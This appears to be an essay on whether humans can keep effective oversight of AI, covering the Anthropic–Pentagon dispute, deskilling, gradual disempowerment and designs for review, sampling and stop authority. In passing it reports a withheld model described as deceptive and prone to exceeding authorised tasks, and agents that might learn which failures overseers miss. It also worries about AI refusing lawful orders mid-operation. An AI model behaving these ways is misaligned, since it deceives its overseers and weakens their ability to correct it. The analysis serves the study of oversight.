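The Pentagon also had other suppliers. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May it had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. A developer that refuses to permit a use can keep its own model out of it, but if a competitor agrees, the work still gets done with the competitor's model. The same is true for the benefits office's developer if the office can buy a fraud detector elsewhere.

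A developer that kept enough control to enforce its terms against the Pentagon would give the Pentagon a better legal reason to exclude it. National Law Review points out that, under the majority's reasoning, the government could designate a software company as a supply-chain risk simply because the company can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, or can change its product through updates. Many ordinary software companies can do both.

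### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's main argument is about who has the right to decide. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the appeals case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about the conduct of war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the American people. Voters can replace a president whose military policy they dislike, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic.

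The government also worries that AI software could fail during an operation. A commander planning a rescue needs to know beforehand whether the software will work, and a refusal halfway through could get people killed, even if the supplier meant well. Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

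Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons is also about reliability. It says today's best AI models are too unreliable for this use, which would endanger both American troops and civilians. It objects to mass domestic surveillance on the grounds that it violates fundamental rights. More capable models could eventually resolve the first objection, but they would make the second more serious because they could be used to watch more people.

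Anthropic denies that it wanted to run military operations. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, Amodei has said that the military makes operational decisions and that the two exceptions concern "high-level usage areas". *Anthropic vs DoW 6 the court rules* cites sworn testimony by Sarah Heck, an Anthropic executive, that the company never expressed interest in an approving role and that the government never raised its fear of disruption during the negotiations. On this account, Anthropic asked for two standing rules, and officers would not have needed its permission for particular attacks.

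Someone has to interpret even a standing rule. If Claude recommends targets and an officer approves each one in two seconds, it is debatable whether the weapon is fully autonomous. The government has reason not to want a supplier to settle such cases. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, has denied that the department wants to use AI for either purpose, according to Fox News. If that is true, the Pentagon would have lost little by accepting the two exceptions, except in disputed cases like this one. Anthropic would have lost just as little by dropping them, if it could be sure that the Pentagon would never change its mind.

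Both sides argue from AI's unpredictability. At the appeals hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Katsas said the model was still unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That unpredictability is a good reason to worry that Claude might refuse a lawful order, and at least as good a reason not to let it choose whom to kill without a person checking.

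The government's argument from democracy seems strongest against a supplier that tries to control military policy after selling its product. It is weaker as a reason to punish a company for not selling on the government's terms, because the government can buy from someone else. Elected officials can change the law, but until they do, a promise to stay within "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as existing law does. The contract would allow surveillance that most people would find alarming if the law permits it.

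### The Pentagon's own rule on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon already limits its use of autonomous weapons. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The version issued in January 2023 requires such weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

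The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. A commander might exercise judgement by deciding where and when to activate a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly allow people to exercise control long before an attack. The weapon must be tested realistically, and senior officials must approve most new kinds before development and again before use in the field. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including certain supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

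Anthropic's contract term was stricter than the directive because it ruled out a use that the directive allows after review. The Pentagon can see whether its own units are following the directive, but it also decides what counts as "appropriate", grants the exceptions and can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. The contract term was harder to change because neither side could rewrite it alone, but Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon was following it.

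### Withholding a release

A developer can withhold a model instead of monitoring how customers use it. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards for alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people want from it. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

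This is close to what the fourth premise describes. OpenAI refused to release the model, so its customers could not use it. The restriction did not depend on customers keeping a promise or on the model recognising a bad request. It also dealt with a problem that a contract could not have solved, because a customer can promise to use a model responsibly but not that the model will stay within its instructions.

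But withholding a model from customers does not stop the developer from using it, and an AI agent that exceeds its instructions can do damage inside the company that made it. The developer also sets the standard and decides whether the model meets it. In this case, OpenAI applied its standard even though this put it at some disadvantage, and it says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Outsiders would find it harder to notice if a developer quietly relaxed its standard and released the model on time.

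The delay was also short. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The delay served its purpose if the newer model fixed the problems, but either way OpenAI can withhold only its own models.

### Which humans are in control

At every stage of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, humans controlled Claude. Anthropic's staff trained it, military officials used it, Hegseth ordered its removal and judges ruled on whether he could. Knowing only that humans were in control would not have been enough to predict whether Claude would help monitor millions of Americans.

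Suppose a minister tells the benefits office to use an AI system to search for fraud suspects, which the law allows but the developer's contract forbids. If the office goes ahead, the developer has failed to limit how its system is used. If the office holds back, a private company has blocked a lawful decision by an elected government, and the minister has formal but not real authority to set policy. In both cases, one human controls the system and another loses control of it.

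The fourth premise can be true of everyone only if everyone has a veto. If five parties could each block any use of a system, and each independently blocked one proposed use in ten, only 59% of proposals would go ahead. Those vetoes would protect well against misuse, but nobody could rely on the system to do what they had authorised, which is what the Pentagon complained about.

The people with the most at stake often have no veto. The Americans whose records an agency might search, or the claimants whom the benefits office might investigate, depend on elections, courts or the developer to block such uses. This is one reason to value a developer's limits even when the developer has no special right to set policy.

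A government can also use a developer's control over its customers. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released a constrained version of Mythos called Fable, the US government used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from the model. According to Schneier on Security, Anthropic could not tell Americans and foreigners apart, so it shut off access for everyone, including the Americans whom the order was not meant to affect. Harris and Cho report that the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

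*Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* argues that both the government and Anthropic showed in those weeks how far they could restrict what others do with AI. The alternative is a model with public weights that runs on the user's own hardware. Nobody can revoke such a model, as The Daily Star's *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable* observes. The article cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that local AI can cost 10% to 30% more, and suggests that Washington's actions have made the extra cost easier to justify. A benefits office that paid it would no longer fear losing its system overnight. It could also search for as many fraud suspects as it liked, and the developer would have no practical way to stop it.

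## Whether oversight lasts as people rely on AI and AI improves

An organisation that oversees its AI system well today could lose the ability to do so even if its rules stay the same. The fifth premise of the argument for human control is that people's control lasts as the use of AI grows and AI improves. Suppose the benefits office's system improves until it gets only one claim in 1,000 wrong. It would make two mistakes a day instead of 100, and each reviewer would come across one about every two and a half days. If the reviewers still caught 60% of the mistakes, they would correct about one a day between them. They would add errors overall if they overturned more right decisions than that.

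Claimants would be much better off with this system, even if nobody checked it. But an update or a change in the benefit rules could make it worse again, and the office would then depend on reviewers used to seeing 999 right decisions for every wrong one.

### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that engineers automate a plant partly because they think its operators are unreliable, but leave the operators whatever tasks they could not automate. Usually that means watching the machinery and taking over when it fails. Taking over is harder than ordinary operation because something unusual has happened, and the operators have had little practice even at the ordinary work. Watching is also hard, because even motivated people struggle to pay attention for long to a display that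 barely changes. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

She also noticed that the first operators of an automated plant can draw on skills they learned by running it manually, but their successors cannot. The benefits office might therefore have good reviewers for ten years because they all used to decide claims themselves, then lose its ability to oversee the system as they retire.

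The World Economic Forum's July 2026 essay *The oversight paradox* applies the same reasoning to office work. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may become less able to notice what a contract has left out. The essay criticises the EU's AI Act for largely assuming that the relationship between people's competence and AI's abilities stays the same. It suggests asking whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI.

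### Polish doctors working without AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied that question in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They looked at doctors who use a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of these doctors' performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

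In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Because the clinics were taking part in a randomised trial, they used the tool on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when the doctors were getting used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

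Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four clinics. On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%, no better than the doctors had managed without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have overestimated the benefits of such tools by comparing doctors who used them with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse.

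The fall has several other possible explanations. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long they took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do much of the searching. The later patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age, but only by dividing patients into under 60 and 60 or over. On the other hand, more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas.

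A few doctors may account for much of the fall. The rate among the five female doctors dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while among the 14 male doctors it dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be chance. The clinics with the highest rates at the start also fell furthest, as would be expected if some had just had an unusually good three months. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

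Even if the AI did cause the fall, doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience are unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated, focused and responsible when they worked without the tool. Such a habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge, though the study did not test this. Some specialists also doubt that AI has this effect at all. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal" about similar tools. The Polish result is a good reason for hospitals to keep measuring how well doctors work without AI, but it is too weak to show that AI generally makes them worse.

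### How overseeing agents could weaken the overseer

The Polish doctors still did examinations themselves on some days, but people who hand whole tasks to AI agents may get less practice. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi extend Bainbridge's argument to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than its user can examine them, so the user takes shortcuts. Experienced developers may assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. The more they rely on these shortcuts, the less they practise looking for evidence and know about the code they are supposed to review. Someone who learns a new kind of work with an agent's help may never become good enough at it to check the agent.

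Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe how poor oversight could make AI harder to oversee. Developers commonly use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. A tired user might approve a confident summary that an alert user would have questioned. If the developer counts this approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which encourage the next user to approve without looking closely. This could happen even if nobody at the company wanted it. An agent might also learn which of its failures people tend to miss.

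One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and her co-authors reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Another objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI reliably does what people want. They reply that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would require, and that training AI on the approval of inattentive people could make the problem worse. They agree that better explanations and records would help, but say a person needs concentration and skill to use them.

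Their argument combines fatigue with a lasting loss of understanding, and the two have different remedies. A developer who stops paying attention after 50 permission prompts may be alert again the next morning, but a night's rest will not restore a developer's understanding of the code. The evidence for lasting damage is weaker than the evidence for fatigue. Much of it comes from self-reports or from other activities, such as an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. The feedback loop is a plausible prediction, and the paper describes it as "potential". Goldsmith-Pinkham's radiologists rejected far fewer of the AI's findings by the second year. This is closer to the long-term evidence needed to support the argument, but the radiologists may simply have learned which findings to trust.

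### Competition between organisations

An organisation can slow the loss of skill by having its staff regularly work without AI, but this costs money. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that competition will push organisations to take people out of decisions altogether.

They argue that economies and governments serve people's interests as well as they do because people deliberately influence them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because both depend on people's work. Past machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. AI may eventually do almost all mental work better and more cheaply. Companies and governments would then need people less, and people who earned less would have less influence as customers.

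If AI makes better and faster decisions about investments and suppliers, a company that checks each one will be slower and more expensive than a competitor that doesn't. Companies may also stop training people for work they expect AI to take over, so skills could decline before the AI is ready. Companies that profit from AI can then use their money to influence laws and public opinion in its favour. People can gradually lose their say over the result in this way, as each organisation does what is sensible for itself, even if no AI seizes power or improves suddenly.

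The strength of this pressure depends on how much mistakes cost the company. Suppose an insurer pays its reviewers £30 an hour and they spend nine minutes on each claim, so each review costs £4.50. They catch 60% of the AI's mistakes and, for simplicity, never overturn a right decision. If the AI gets 5% of claims wrong, reviewing 100 claims costs £450 and prevents three mistakes, so the reviewers are worth their pay only if each mistake would cost the insurer at least £150. That threshold rises as the AI improves, to £750 if it gets 1% of claims wrong and £7,500 if it gets 0.1% wrong.

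### The case that institutions will keep people in control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect organisations to have good reasons to stay in control of AI. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products and adopting them. In fields where mistakes are serious, they expect adoption to trail decades behind what AI can do, because organisations have to change how they work and satisfy regulators. They also warn that an AI's exam results are a poor guide to its usefulness in a real job. They expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work, since badly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes to be good business.

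The two sides disagree about several premises:

| Premise | Kulveit and colleagues | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| What AI will replace | Eventually, almost all mental work | Many tasks, while people do more of the work of controlling AI |
| How quickly it will spread where mistakes are serious | As quickly as competition drives it, and perhaps faster than regulators can respond | Slowly, often decades behind what AI can do |
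| What happens to companies that drop oversight | They outcompete the companies that keep it | Their mistakes cost them money, customers and legal trouble |
| Whether laws can preserve human control | Companies that gain from AI will use their influence to weaken them | Laws can make control both easier and more necessary |

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe, with each change reinforcing the next and no serious opposition. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects people to organise, resist and change course, as they have with earlier technologies. But he does not find this especially comforting, because he thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict.

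Kulveit and colleagues had considered whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. They argued that people might try to protect their economic position through politics, but companies would by then have more influence over politics too. Jedlička makes a good case that there would be opposition, but says less about why it would succeed.

Narayanan and Kapoor have critics too. *ai is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The objection is fair, since a slow start is compatible with either side's predictions, but it doesn't show that companies will abandon oversight. The essay also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right.

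The evidence from 2026 differs by type of work. In software, Anthropic made automated review the default for its coding agent within months, and reported that businesses using it submitted more code changes. A company that still required developers to approve every command might find it hard to compete. In radiology, doctors in the studies still read the scans themselves, even though an AI in one study missed fewer clots than they did. Developers can often undo a bad edit, while a missed clot can kill a patient and lead to a lawsuit. So far, competition seems to have weakened oversight faster where mistakes are less serious, which both sides could have predicted.

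EU law also gives some support to each side, because the EU has made human oversight of high-risk systems compulsory but has postponed the requirement.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest where the organisation does not pay for its mistakes. Cigna reportedly expected only about 5% of patients to appeal against its denials. If the insurer in the example above paid only for the 5% of mistakes that customers appealed against, each successful appeal would have to cost it £3,000 to make the reviewers worth employing, even if the AI got 5% of claims wrong. If the AI got 0.1% wrong, each successful appeal would have to cost £150,000.

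The benefits office has no competitors to lose customers to, but it does have a budget. A minister who learns that another country runs a similar system without reviewers may question the need to pay five of them. The claimants could vote against the minister, but they are outnumbered by voters who will never have a claim refused.

### A proof that nobody can read

Both the loss of skill and the cost of reviewers would matter less if people could confirm an AI's work without following it themselves. Mathematicians did this in November 2026 with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it as 17 million lines of code. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

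Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called a kernel checks that each step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. This check does not depend on why anyone chose a step, or whether a person or an AI wrote it. A day after the release, people who develop and use Lean certified that the proof was correct.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they checked the proof. Experts had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Dozens of people ran the proof's code and got the same result, and two separate tools confirmed that the code proved exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several checking programs, some by outside contributors and in different programming languages, then accepted an exported copy of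 the proof, which could not run any malicious code hidden in the original.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of the independent programs checked the whole proof in under half an hour. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, used an AI agent to run his checks, but the result came from the programs, which anyone could run again.

The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. This gives the checkers an advantage over a second AI, which may share the first one's mistakes. But even separate checkers can fail together if someone sets out to fool them. In July, the release notes for Lean (2026) disclosed a bug that allowed a malicious program to get a false proof past the kernel. An independent checker had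 a different bug, and a researcher showed that a single false proof could exploit both. Developers fixed the two bugs before Alpöge released his proof. Two of the checkers that accepted it also come with mathematical proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

People still had to read the statement of the theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is easy to write down a complicated claim, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove that instead. The kernel would accept the proof, because it doesn't check whether the claim matches its name. Mathematicians could trust 17 million lines they had not read because they had carefully read the short statement at the end.

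People could accept that the Riemann Hypothesis was true before they understood why. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. So people can sometimes control work that they could not have done and cannot even follow, but they need a precise statement of what they want and a way to test the result that does not rely on the AI that produced it.

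### Decisions with no independent check

Few decisions in organisations meet both requirements fully, although many meet them in part.

| Decision | A check that doesn't rely on the AI | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| How much housing payment is due | An ordinary program repeats the calculation | Whether the income figures are true |
| Whether to accept a change to some software | Tests, or occasionally a formal proof | Cases that the tests leave out, or a goal that someone described badly |
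| Whether a scan shows a blood clot | Specialists' opinions and later scans | Clots that nobody ever finds |
| Whether to grant a loan | The borrower repays or does not | Whether rejected applicants would have repaid |
| Whether a claimant had a good excuse for missing a deadline | Only another person's judgement | Whether that judgement is any better |

The benefits office could check the housing calculation for every claim at almost no cost, so reviewers would not need to do the arithmetic. Decisions about loans and scans are harder to check because the evidence arrives late and, as with bail decisions, is incomplete.

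The office has no formal statement of what makes an excuse for missing the deadline good. It could write one, for example by accepting only excuses that come with a hospital letter. A program could then confirm that every decision followed the rule, including the refusal of a woman who missed the deadline because she was caring for her dying father at home. The check would be flawless, but it would not show whether her excuse was good, which is what the office wanted to know.

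Many of the tasks that organisations now give to AI are hard to check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note that long texts and code often have no single correct answer to compare them with. A company that follows an AI's strategy also cannot find out what a different strategy would have earned. It may have to respond to a competitor within a week, whereas a proof can wait to be checked without causing harm.

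When a decision has no independent check, an organisation depends on people who can still judge the case themselves. But it then has the least financial reason to keep them, because a claimant who cannot prove that a refusal was wrong is unlikely to make the organisation pay for it.

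## Arrangements that make human limits hold

An organisation that wants its overseers to be effective can change how much time they have, which decisions they examine and what happens when they find a mistake. Lawmakers have often required only that a person be involved. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies require, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable because someone is supposedly checking them.

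Suppose the benefits office's system got one claim in four wrong. No minister would let it decide claims alone, but a proposal to add five reviewers would sound cautious, even if each had 54 seconds per case. A rule meant to protect claimants could then help introduce a system that harms them. The EDPS also warns that treating operators as the final safeguard can legitimise defective systems.

Northwell's radiologists corrected far more errors than they introduced, so Green's first criticism is too sweeping if it means that oversight never works. But finding this out required comparing the radiologists' decisions with the right answers, and few offices that rely on human oversight have made such a comparison.

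### Testing oversight before relying on it

Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should show by experiment that its form of oversight works. Early experiments could use members of the public, and later ones could use the practitioners who would oversee the algorithm. The agency would also need public approval, and would have to track overrides once the algorithm was in use.

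An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, called for the Act to require randomised trials of oversight as part of the checks that high-risk systems must pass. It described an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The final Act requires oversight to be effective but does not expressly require a trial.

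The benefits office could run a test on 2,000 past claims whose right answers it has already established. Reviewers would work through them with the system's answers on the screen. At 12 minutes a claim, this would take the five reviewers about 13 working days. The claims would include about 100 wrong decisions, enough to estimate a hit rate of 80% to within about 8 percentage points. Testing another 2,000 claims at 54 seconds each would take one more day and show how many more wrong decisions reviewers miss at the faster pace.

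Tests like this can change a decision. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed biased advice as readily as fair advice. That result would have given an agency good reason to reconsider if it had defended a biased hiring system on the grounds that recruiters would correct it.

However, a three-week test cannot show how reviewers will behave after a year of finding few mistakes, and its results may no longer apply once the system is updated. The office also needs to know the right answers. It can establish whether someone's income was below the limit, but people may disagree about whether a refusal was fair, and a precise hit rate for unfair refusals would hide that disagreement. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a research seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, suggests measuring long-term outcomes as well as overrides, and comparing different ways of organising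 the work.

### Planning for overseers who fail

Johann Laux, a co-author of *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, has proposed a way of designing oversight that expects overseers to make mistakes and have bad incentives. He calls it institutionalised distrust and takes the idea from democratic theory. Elections, courts and divided powers all assume that officials may behave badly, and they give citizens better grounds for trusting a government. The EDPS summarises Laux's six principles, which in the benefits office might mean the following:

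- Justification: the office explains in writing why it needs the system.
- Periodic mandates: auditors serve limited terms, so that they do not grow too close to the office.
- Collective decisions: several people share important judgements, which makes one person's bias matter less.
- Limited powers: each overseeing body has a narrow remit.
- Legal accountability: claimants can challenge the office in court.
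- Transparency: the office publishes how its oversight works, including the test results.

The case for these principles rests on an analogy with democracy. Laux accepts that they would not remove all risk from AI, and the EDPS warns that they may fail in an organisation whose unwritten norms are biased. The principles also have drawbacks. An auditor who leaves after two years takes their knowledge of the system with them, and people who share a decision may each leave the hard work to someone else. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring system, they found that two designated overseers could each assume the other was responsible.

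Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI's report on one patient. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and can lead to retraining the system or changing the work around it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts, for instance when a hospital's compliance officer uses patients' reports to insist that the developer retrain a model.

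In the benefits office, the reviewers would provide real-time oversight, an analyst could watch the error rate, and a compliance officer could check that claimants receive the reasons they are owed. Each needs to hear from the others. For example, a reviewer who corrects the same payslip error for five people in a week could report it to the analyst, who could then help everyone with a similar payslip. Gaube and colleagues have applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These exercises exposed gaps in the plans but did not test whether the layers reduce harm.

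### Which claims to read

The five reviewers have 30 working hours a day between them. At 12 minutes a case, they can examine 150 of the 2,000 claims, and the other 1,850 go out unread. Suppose the extra time gives them a hit rate of 80% and a false override rate of 5%. The office can hold the selected claims until a reviewer has finished with them.

If the office picks the 150 claims at random, about 7.5 of the decisions will be wrong. The reviewers will correct six of these and overturn about seven right decisions, slightly increasing the number of errors. The office could instead pick the claims most likely to have been decided wrongly, such as those where income records conflict with what the claimant declared. If 20% of these decisions are wrong, the same reviewers will correct 24 and overturn six right ones.

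| How the office picks 150 claims | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions overturned | Margin of error on the system's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6 | 7 | About 3.5 points each day |
| By risk | 24 | 6 | Unknown for the 1,850 unread claims |
| 50 at random, 100 by risk | 18 | 6 | About 6 points each day, or 2.7 over a five-day week |

Picking by risk corrects four times as many mistakes, but only if the office can tell which claims are risky. A mistake that looks ordinary, or one that the system makes with high confidence, may never reach a reviewer. A review may also delay money for people whose claims were right. With the split in the last row, the office gives up six corrections a day so that it can also monitor the claims that look safe.

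Reviewing only a sample of decisions leaves most people without protection. The EDPS points out that reviewers often examine the sample only after the decisions have taken effect, and that errors affecting people outside it may go unnoticed.

### How a limit can hold while mistakes get through

Random sampling measures how often the system makes mistakes, though it corrects few of them. If 5% of a random sample of 150 claims are wrong, the error rate for all 2,000 is probably within about 3.5 percentage points of that. This is precise enough to enforce a rule that the system stops when more than 10% of a day's sample is wrong.

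If the reviewers found every mistake in the sample, a system with a 5% error rate would trigger the rule by chance on about one working day in 280, or roughly once a year. If an update then raised the error rate to 15%, the rule would stop the system on the first day about 95% of the time.

The office would have a working limit on the system, and the minister could control its error rate, even though the great majority of its mistakes would still reach claimants. A random sample tends to resemble the whole, so reviewers can estimate the error rate for 2,000 claims by checking 150. But the sample gives an individual claimant almost no protection, because a reviewer can find out whether her refusal was wrong only by opening her file. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the files they open, a claimant whom the system wrongly refuses has a 6% chance that a reviewer will correct the decision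 that day.

The system can also stay within the limit while failing a small group. Suppose 40 of each day's claimants are self-employed, and an update makes the system get all their claims wrong. The overall error rate would rise from 5% to 6.9%, well below the level at which the system stops. A random sample of 150 claims would include only about three from self-employed people. The EDPS recommends choosing samples that can reveal differences between groups, and the office could set a separate limit for each group it worries about. Checking 20 self-employed claims a day would take four hours and expose this fault immediately, but the office would have time to check 20 fewer claims from everyone else.

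Reviewers who miss mistakes also make the system look better than it is. If they catch 80% of mistakes, an error rate of 5% looks like 4%, which the office can correct for if it knows their hit rate. If they catch 14%, a system that got half of all claims wrong would seem to get only 7% wrong, and the rule would take more than three weeks on average to stop it. The limit on the system therefore depends on the reviewers' hit rate, so the office has to measure that too.

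### Planting known errors

Occasionally, and at unpredictable moments, airport security software adds a fictional weapon to an X-ray of luggage, then immediately shows the screener whether they caught it. The EDPS describes this technique, called Threat Image Projection, as a way to keep people alert when real threats are rare.

The benefits office could plant wrong decisions among the claims its reviewers read. If they caught 7 of 50, their hit rate would be 14%, give or take about 10 percentage points. Even this rough estimate would show that the office's assumed hit rate of 80% was wrong. Over a month of 20 working days, 50 planted claims would take less than 2% of the reviewers' time.

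Fifty planted errors are much less informative about individual reviewers. Each reviewer would see ten, and one who catches 14% of errors would miss all ten about 22% of the time. The results are a better basis for changing everyone's workload than for deciding whom to discipline. If reviewers thought they could lose their jobs for missing an error, they might treat every unusual claim as a test and override the AI too often.

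Anthropic's trial with planted commands shows that this method can expose poor oversight that would not show up in approval records. There is less evidence that planting errors makes people better at the job. The EDPS says planted errors keep screeners attentive but gives no figures. However, it cites research in which people who experienced a system's failures during training showed less automation bias. This suggests the office should at least show new reviewers some of the system's real mistakes.

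Making realistic errors takes most of the effort. Reviewers would easily spot a refusal with an obviously wrong date of birth, so the test would overstate how well they catch real errors. The office should instead copy mistakes the system has made. It should also plant correct decisions that look odd, to measure how often reviewers overturn them, and it must ensure that a planted refusal never reaches a real claimant.

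### Reading override records

An office can count how often its staff override a system, but the count alone doesn't show how well they oversee it. Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that someone will suffer domestic violence. An outside audit, which the EDPS cites, found that officers accepted 95% of VioGén's recommendations. That could mean that the officers deferred to it too readily, or that it was usually right.

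Green argues that calls for frequent overrides are misleading. Suppose the benefits office told its reviewers to override at least 5% of the system's decisions, to prove they were paying attention. A reviewer who read nothing could meet the target by picking claims at random, and the office could not tell from the number of overrides.

The records are more useful when they include the reason for each override and a later check of whether it was right. In the risk-selected sample, the reviewers make about 30 overrides a day, and giving them all a second reading would take six hours, a fifth of the team's time. This would catch some of the six mistaken overrides before they affected anyone. It would not reveal the six wrong decisions the reviewers accepted, so the office would still need planted errors or a second reading of some approvals.

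Changes over time can also be informative. If overrides fall by half in a month when neither the system nor the claims have changed, the reviewers may be tired or a manager may have discouraged overrides. The record doesn't show which, so someone has to ask.

### Protecting the authority to stop

In Gaube and colleagues' medical example, a radiologist who notices a bad output can correct that report. A committee can restrict the AI to certain groups of patients. The head of the clinical team can suspend it for the conditions where it is failing, then tell the hospital's technical staff and the developer. Each has a power suited to what they can see, and nobody has to choose between correcting one report and shutting down the AI entirely.

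The benefits office could give its analyst the power to suspend the system for one type of claim. If the analyst's manager has a target for how many claims to process, the analyst may hesitate to use that power, just as penalties deter reviewers from overriding. A rule agreed in advance makes suspending the system easier, because the analyst only has to show that the error rate passed 10%. The office could also require the compliance officer's consent before anyone switches the system back on, so that a manager with a growing backlog cannot do it alone.

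The power to stop an AI system is of little use without a plan for handling its work. Suppose it takes half an hour to decide a claim from scratch. If the whole system stopped, the five reviewers could decide 60 claims a day and the other 1,940 would wait. If the analyst suspended the system only for the 40 self-employed claimants, the reviewers could decide those claims in 20 of their combined 30 hours and spend the other ten checking 50 of the remaining claims. After a faulty update, the easiest plan may be to go back to the previous version, if the office has kept it and the developer still supports it.

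These proposals are supported by argument and worked examples rather than trials. Their main drawbacks are false alarms and the need for spare capacity. The 10% rule would stop an ordinary system about once a year, and thousands of claimants could wait longer for their money. Raising the limit to 15% would almost eliminate false alarms, but a system that got 12% of claims wrong would then run for about eight working days on average before the rule stopped it, instead of one or two.

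### Giving reviewers something to check against

A reviewer with 12 minutes can read a whole file, but the file may contain the same mistake that caused the system's error. Phoning the claimant could settle the matter. If a call takes ten minutes, phoning all 150 people would take 25 of the team's 30 hours. Phoning the 30 whose files leave the most doubt would take five hours, so the team would examine 25 fewer claims.

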